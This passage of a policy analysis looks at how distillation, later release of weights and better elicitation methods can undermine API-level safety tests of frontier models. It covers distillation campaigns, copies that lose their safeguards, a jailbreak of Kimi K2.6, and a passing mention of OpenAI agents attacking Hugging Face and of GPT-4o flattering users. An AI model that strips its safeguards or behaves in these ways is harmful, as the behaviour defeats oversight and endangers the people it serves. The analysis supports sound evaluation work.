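Defenders of API-level testing can reply that they only claimed to measure misuse. A test of what malicious customers can do has not failed because a company lost control of its own experiment, or because someone broke into its offices. This reply is fair unless a company or government treats a good result as evidence that the model is safe in general. Testing before release would not have been enough here either, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

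## Copying through the API and later open release

People who have neither an account with the developer nor a copy of the weights can also gain access to a closed model's abilities. A competitor can collect the model's answers through the API and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The developer can also publish the weights later. Either way, even if an evaluator correctly measured what customers could do, a similar ability may later become available without the classifiers, account checks and bans that restricted those customers.

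### How distillation works

The copier sends the original model many prompts, records its answers and trains another model, called the student, to give similar ones. If there are N prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, with recorded answers y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student gives the recorded answer to prompt i, so L falls as the student becomes more likely to answer as the original did. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same calculation. The copier needs only the text of the answers, which any customer can see.

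Developers often distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method widely used and legitimate. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission. It says these competitors also had Claude grade answers, and that copiers may collect tasks for reinforcement learning. A model trained this way does more than imitate, so it could in principle outperform the original on the tasks it was trained on.

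### The allegations

Just Security traces the accusations to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US House committee. The same day, according to Fox News, Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning. Anthropic published figures for three Chinese companies later that month.

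In a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the letter at length.

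| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba (22 April to 5 June 2026) | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

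The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day over 45 days. A busy programmer might send that many, which helps explain why developers look for coordination between accounts as well as heavy use of a single account. Copiers can also switch to new models quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

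The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

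Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but one of the 12 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. These problems do not refute the main charge, but they are a reason to be cautious about the advisory's account of which models were used to train which others.

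The companies have said little in reply. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report WSVN published as *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

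China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American companies that have trained on Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American company, did use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk also admitted in court that xAI had trained on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. But showing that distillation is common does not answer the allegation that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to do it.

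### How much ability a copy inherits

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, is the most prominent disputed case. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion weights and beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks. Six days after the launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3.

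The public evidence is limited. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. A model trained on Claude's answers would be expected to do this, but some of it could also come from conversations with Claude posted online. Shen (2026) reports, in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

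Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June, about five weeks before K3's launch. Training a model of K3's size from scratch probably takes longer than that, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the later stages of training, unless it had earlier access. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer, and the agencies say it did.

The amount of text also suggests that distillation mostly refines a model that has already learned a great deal from other data. If Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 144 billion tokens, or about 1% of the data for a model trained on 15 trillion. A small amount of well-chosen text can still matter a lot late in training, as customers' fine-tuning shows. But nobody outside the companies can say how good K3 or Qwen would have been without distillation.

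A copy may be better than the original at some tasks, so an evaluator's results for the original cannot serve as an upper limit on what the copy can do. According to CBS News, Moonshot claims that K3 did better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Its launch announcement, quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, also acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and those two models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. That would be plausible if a company only copied one model, but the companies named in the advisory allegedly copied several and also trained their own.

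Copiers can collect only the answers the product gives them, so if it refuses to write working exploits, they will get few examples. But the campaigns Anthropic describes targeted coding, tool use and long tasks, which are general skills that also help with cyberattacks. Anthropic did not list dangerous biology among the targets, so distillation may spread cyber risk faster than biological risk.

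### How much of the safeguards a copy inherits

Classifiers, account checks and bans do not carry over to the copied model, because they are separate from the answers the copier collects. Trained refusals carry over only if the copier includes refusals in the training data. Someone who collects coding answers has no particular reason to keep examples of Claude declining to help with a weapon.

Anthropic's claim that illicit copies are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards is therefore plausible, but the company has a commercial interest in the subject and has not published a measurement to support the claim. A test would compare refusal rates in the original, the copy, and a version of the copy trained without the original's answers, but outsiders cannot make that last version.

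Tests of a finished model show only how well protected it is. In about a week, the security company Mindgard got Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, to give dangerous information about weapons and cyberattacks. The model at first refused some of the most directly harmful requests, so it had some training to refuse. The experiment can't show whether those refusals came from Moonshot or from an American model's answers.

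A copier may also add controls. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its models to steer conversations away from those subjects. A copy can therefore have strict controls on political topics but weak ones on weapons. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios warned in April that distillation could strip away guardrails meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That warning also concerned political content, so it is not evidence about protections against weapons or hacking.

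### Defences that can disturb a test

Developers' defences against copying could make API-level tests less accurate. The agencies recommend that companies subtly change their answers to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers could secretly send these users to a weaker model.

An evaluator's automated tests can look like distillation because they send many similar prompts from a new account at all hours. If the developer mistook the tests for distillation and answered with a different model, the evaluator might record that model's low score as the score of the model under test. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't make Claude worse for legitimate customers, but an evaluator using ordinary accounts would struggle to check whether it has succeeded. Evaluators who have an agreement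 with the developer can ask for an exemption and for confirmation of which model answered.

### Models whose weights come out later

Some developers begin by serving a model themselves and release the weights afterwards.

| Model | First offered | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 (xAI) | November 2023 | March 2024 | About 4 months |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | August 2025 | About 12 months |
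| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | Announced for 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | 6 October 2026, as an API preview | Announced for 27 October 2026 | 21 days |

CBS News later described K3 as an open-weight model, so Moonshot appears to have gone ahead.

For Grok-1, xAI published the base model, the version that had not yet been trained to be a chatbot. Tests of the chatbot covered different weights, and the published weights had no trained refusals to remove. There is no sign that xAI tested either model with malicious fine-tuning before releasing it. Both releases came before a 2026 paper on open-weight models, in which Casper and colleagues said they knew of such tests only for gpt-oss.

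Moonshot's claims at K3's launch were about the model's benchmark performance, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Such results are little indication of what someone could do with the weights after removing the model's refusals.

An outside evaluator who started on the day K3 launched would have had seven business days before the announced release, and one who started with the Large 4 preview would have had 15, both short of the Code of Practice's 20 business days. A developer that has planned both dates can run its tests before the first one, so a short gap does not prove that it skipped them. But a short gap makes it hard for outsiders who get access only at launch to finish in time to affect the release decision.

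Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show why the order matters. In April 2025 the company reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Altered copies also spread. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for models with their refusals removed.

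Casper and colleagues see staged release as a possible safeguard in itself, because the developer can watch how people use the model and change its plans before publishing the weights. A preview can reveal uses that evaluators did not think of, but it will not show what happens when people alter the weights freely, because preview customers cannot do that.

### How long the interface limits access

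Even if a developer never publishes its weights and nobody copies its model, other companies' open models will eventually reach a similar level. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. Casper and colleagues cited older estimates of six to twelve months. The studies measured different things, so the lower figures are only weak evidence that the lag has shrunk.

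Suppose a developer offers a leading model for a year. If open models lag by four months, the developer's API limits access to that level of ability for a third of the year; if they lag by seven months, for a little more than half. After that, someone the developer has banned can use an open model that is about as capable.

GPT-6 Astra was released in early September 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, one with similar cybersecurity skills would appear between January and April 2027. The actual date could be well outside that range, because the lag is an average that varies between abilities, and a company that trains a model this capable may decide not to publish its weights. An open model could also arrive sooner, since Moonshot says K3 came close to Fable 5 on some tasks within weeks.

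An available model can still be hard to run. At half a byte per weight, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so holding it in memory would take at least 18 processors with 80 GB each. Most individuals would have to rent it from a company that could add its own safeguards. Moonshot's price at launch was $15 per million output tokens, according to Fortune, compared with $50 for Fable. A criminal group or a state, however, could afford to run its own copy.

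Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on closed models blocked some of its work because it resembled hacking, so the company used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, made a similar argument in a July letter defending open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

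### Whether the closed model's test should cover this

Defenders of API-level testing can argue that publishing the weights is a separate decision, which should trigger its own tests. This is a good answer when the developer tests again, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. The earlier API-level result then remains valid, and condition 3 holds, for the period when the model was closed. The answer fails if the developer relies on the old result when it publishes the weights, or leaves too little time to act on a new one. It also doesn't cover distillation, because the original developer doesn't decide when a competitor releases a copy.

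If a competitor builds an open model independently, the competitor is responsible for it. The closed model did not cause the danger from the open model, and it adds less risk once an equally capable open model exists. Governments still need to know about the open model, but they should learn about it by testing that model.

If the competitor trained on the closed model's answers, the closed model has contributed to the danger by making it arrive sooner. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 malicious customers caused an expected 0.001 disasters a year. Suppose that an open model at the same level makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed, which raises the figure to 0.01. If distillation brings that model forward by five months, it adds

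0.01 × 5/12 ≈ 0.004

or about four times the risk from a year of direct misuse. If it brings the model forward by only a week, it adds about 0.0002, a fifth of that risk. Condition 4, that no serious harm comes by another route, may therefore fail badly or hardly at all, depending on a number that nobody has published.

Evaluators could learn something about that number without access to the weights. With the developer's permission, they could collect a closed model's answers through the API, train an open model on them, and measure how much it improved at tasks relevant to serious harm. The result would probably understate what a large company could achieve with millions of exchanges and its own training methods, but it would show whether the answers the safeguards allow are enough to pass on the abilities those safeguards are meant to control.

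## Better methods of drawing out capability after the test

An evaluator who matches attackers on the day of the test can fall behind them later, even if the developer never changes the model or releases its weights, because people keep finding ways to draw more capability from the same weights and computation gets cheaper. Condition 3 requires the match to last for as long as the model matters, so evaluators have to repeat the test or allow for methods nobody has tried yet.

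### Getting more from the same weights

A model's weights determine how it continues a given text, but customers using it through an API decide what text it sees, how long it runs and what happens to its answers. On the practice network, they can add a scaffold that keeps notes, which can stop the model from repeating a failed attack, and a tool that shows it whether a command worked. They can also give it a bigger budget, so that it can continue for longer or start again, and use a second model to compare several plans and choose the most promising.

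Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate of what such methods are worth. They expressed each improvement as the extra training that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with an amount of computation C needs a new method to reach some score, and a model trained with a larger amount C′ reaches that score without the method, the compute-equivalent gain is

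C′ / C

Most of the surveyed methods had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step, which requires no training, had a gain above 9 on many tests. With an elaborate scaffold, GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompts on a set of programming problems, but each problem took about 80 times as much computation as a direct answer.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, which may have favoured tests that suited the new methods. Some of the methods also involved fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so an ordinary test in 2026 already includes much of that gain. Davidson and colleagues' prediction that researchers would keep improving and combining methods is more relevant today. They expected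 diminishing returns from combining methods but did not know whether the total gain had a limit.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software built around the model for a test) and 99.9% with another.

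With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its models. The best score with each harness came from a different reasoning effort setting, but the gap was almost as large when both used the maximum, with Astra scoring 62.7% on Standard and 98.6% on Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $17,300 compared with $26,100.

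Both scores appeared on the same day, so they don't measure progress over time. An earlier case comes closer to doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI examined its attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same model scored 38.3% after the company corrected both problems, while producing about a sixth as much output.

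OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool already used the two settings, and customers could use them through the API. An attacker who built on OpenAI's standard software could therefore have drawn more capability out of the model from the start than an evaluator with a neutral harness. This is a failure of condition 2 as well as a warning about condition 3.

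The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent real-world complexity. A long cyberattack also depends on remembering what has already failed, so a better harness could plausibly help, but there is no reason to expect the same 36-point difference.

### What a larger budget buys

The effect of evaluators spending more is clearer in mathematics. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave five models 68 difficult problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, and the other models solved none.

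Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem number | Solved in the fixed-budget run? | Successes across all attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Yes | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
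| 548 | No | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | No | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have stopped those attempts before they succeeded. But most of the extra spending produced no solutions. Total spending rose from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000, or from about $10,000 to $44,000 per problem solved, and Astra still failed on the other 63. Epoch AI warns that the extra attempts were unsystematic, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from money, luck or changes to the setup.

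Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. That count covers solutions by anyone using any method, including proofs OpenAI released in October, so it does not measure how much more capability people drew out of Astra.

People may also discover that a model already on sale can do something that only a newer one had demonstrated. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that the publicly available Claude Fable reproduced about half of Astra's announced results within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and eWeek notes that the claim needs a like-for-like comparison. Anyone trying to reproduce such results also has the advantage of knowing in advance which problems an AI can solve.

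None of this mathematics is dangerous in itself, but it resembles hacking in that a program can check whether an attempt has worked, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds.

### Computation and cyberattacks

The most relevant measurements come from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026. It describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

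Ordinary criminals can afford these budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators can usually afford them too, though the total grows with the number of tasks and repeats. At that average, ten attempts at each of 80 tasks would cost about $8,000.

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

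The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. When AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI said then that, without the lower token limit, the latest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. It had kept the limit and a simple scaffold to compare models released at different times. The resulting scores are useful for following a trend but understate what an attacker could do.

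The May results also include a gain that came from a change in the model's weights, not from a better method applied to the same model. AISI received a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a version from later in its development, and it completed a second simulated network that no model had finished before. Evaluators who repeat a test need to know which version they have, or they may mistake one kind of improvement for the other.

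*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an attacker could improve an agent without help from experts or a stronger model. The researchers used an open-weight model and practice challenges from a competition for high school students. The model solved 58% of the 36 test challenges in a single attempt. They raised its score to over 80% with less than $36 of computing. The most effective approach was to have the model revise its own instructions after each failure.

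Part of that gain comes from counting a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which suits a private copy of software better than a live system. Wei and colleagues found that small budgets helped much less when attackers could not reset the target, because they had to improve the agent beforehand on similar targets and succeed on the first try.

AISI's simulated networks also lack security features that real ones have, so its results do not show how well a model would attack a defended company. The results also provide little evidence about biology. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would often have to wait for laboratory results, which more tokens cannot supply.

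### When a retest comes too late

Suppose evaluators find that a helpful-only model completes 35% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the developer has decided that 50% would be too dangerous for general sale. Better methods then add 3 percentage points a month. After t months, the best available methods achieve a success rate, in per cent, of

s(t) = 35 + 3t

The model reaches the 50% threshold after five months. If the developer retests it after four months, it scores 47%, and the developer has a month to act. If the developer waits until six months, it scores 53%, and attackers have had a month with a model above the threshold.

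All these numbers are hypothetical, but a steady gain is consistent with AISI's finding about budgets. If each doubling of the budget adds 6 points and the price of computation halves every two months, an attacker who spends the same amount gains 3 points a month without developing any new methods.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means acting at a score below the one considered dangerous. In this example, a developer that retests every six months would need a buffer of 18 points. It would have to act at 32%, so it could not offer the model, which scores 35%, without further protection. If it retested every four months, the buffer would be 12 points and it would have to act at 38%, so it could offer the same model as it is.

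Testing more often is not always better if evaluators have to rush. Suppose a rushed test understates the true success rate by 8 percentage points. Rushed tests every three months would show 36% in the third month and 45% in the sixth, and would not exceed 50% until the ninth, when the true rate was 62%. A careful test every six months would show 53% in the sixth month.

Gains may also come suddenly. If someone publishes a much better scaffold a week after the test, the model could cross the threshold that day, and a retest three or six months later would come too late. Developers therefore need to retest when a significant new method appears as well as at fixed intervals.

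### What a developer can still undo

Defenders of API-level testing can reply that a developer can restrict or withdraw a closed-weight model if a retest finds 47%, just as it can when it discovers misuse. Davidson and colleagues similarly describe API access as reversible, and add that developers may need smaller safety buffers if they monitor how people use a model and respond as its abilities grow.

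Monitoring may also reveal some of the new methods when people use them. An attack that takes 50 million tokens may not stand out by its size, since a $10 job is ordinary for a business customer, but its content might attract attention.

The defenders also argue that attackers will usually prefer the newest model. By the time better scaffolds make last year's model dangerous, this year's may be even more capable, and evaluators will have tested it more recently. This argument is weaker when the older model has lighter safeguards, as with the two Claude models that the bird flu researcher used.

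The reply holds only if the developer acts. Withdrawing a model can disrupt businesses that depend on it, and the developer loses revenue. OpenAI did withdraw an update to GPT-4o, but it had a previous version to restore. Even if a developer restricts a model, it cannot take back instructions or code that a customer has already received.

The reply fails altogether for stolen or published weights. Suppose someone steals the model in the example on the day of the first test. Even if the developer retests on time, finds 47% and restricts its own service, the stolen copy will still reach 50% a month later. If gains continue at the same rate, it will reach 71% after a year. Anyone with a copy benefits whenever public scaffolds improve or computation gets cheaper.

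Developers can still use a retest to warn governments and likely victims about such a copy, but they cannot lower the risk by restricting access. The safety buffer therefore has to cover all the gains people might make while the weights remain useful, and nobody knows how large those gains could be. For models that could help expert teams develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at level 4 of RAND's five levels, partly to stop attackers from using stolen or modified weights.

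### Promises to retest

Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, from September 2023, to retest at three-month intervals. In a review of the first year on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its most recent evaluations finished three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

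Anthropic said the extra days had allowed better elicitation, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. But an employee who had worked on the policy wrote, in the comments on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that there had been significant under-elicitation. The employee added that the models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. A three-day delay matters little in that situation, but under-elicitation would be serious for a model close to a threshold.

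The third version of the policy, from February 2026, replaced this arrangement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. In the invented example, a report after three months would come in time and one after six would not. A report can also rely on earlier test results, so a new report does not necessarily mean that anyone has retested older models with newer methods. A revision in May 2026 changed how Anthropic updates its assessment of individual models between reports, which could help when a new method appears suddenly.

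OpenAI says in its framework that it will reassess models as elicitation improves. Outsiders can interpret a retest more easily if the developer has disclosed how it ran the first test, but some developers have disclosed more than others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for models available in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described measures such as repeated attempts, tools and scaffolds, though OpenAI did not always specify which tests used which technique. The institute found no mention of such measures for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.
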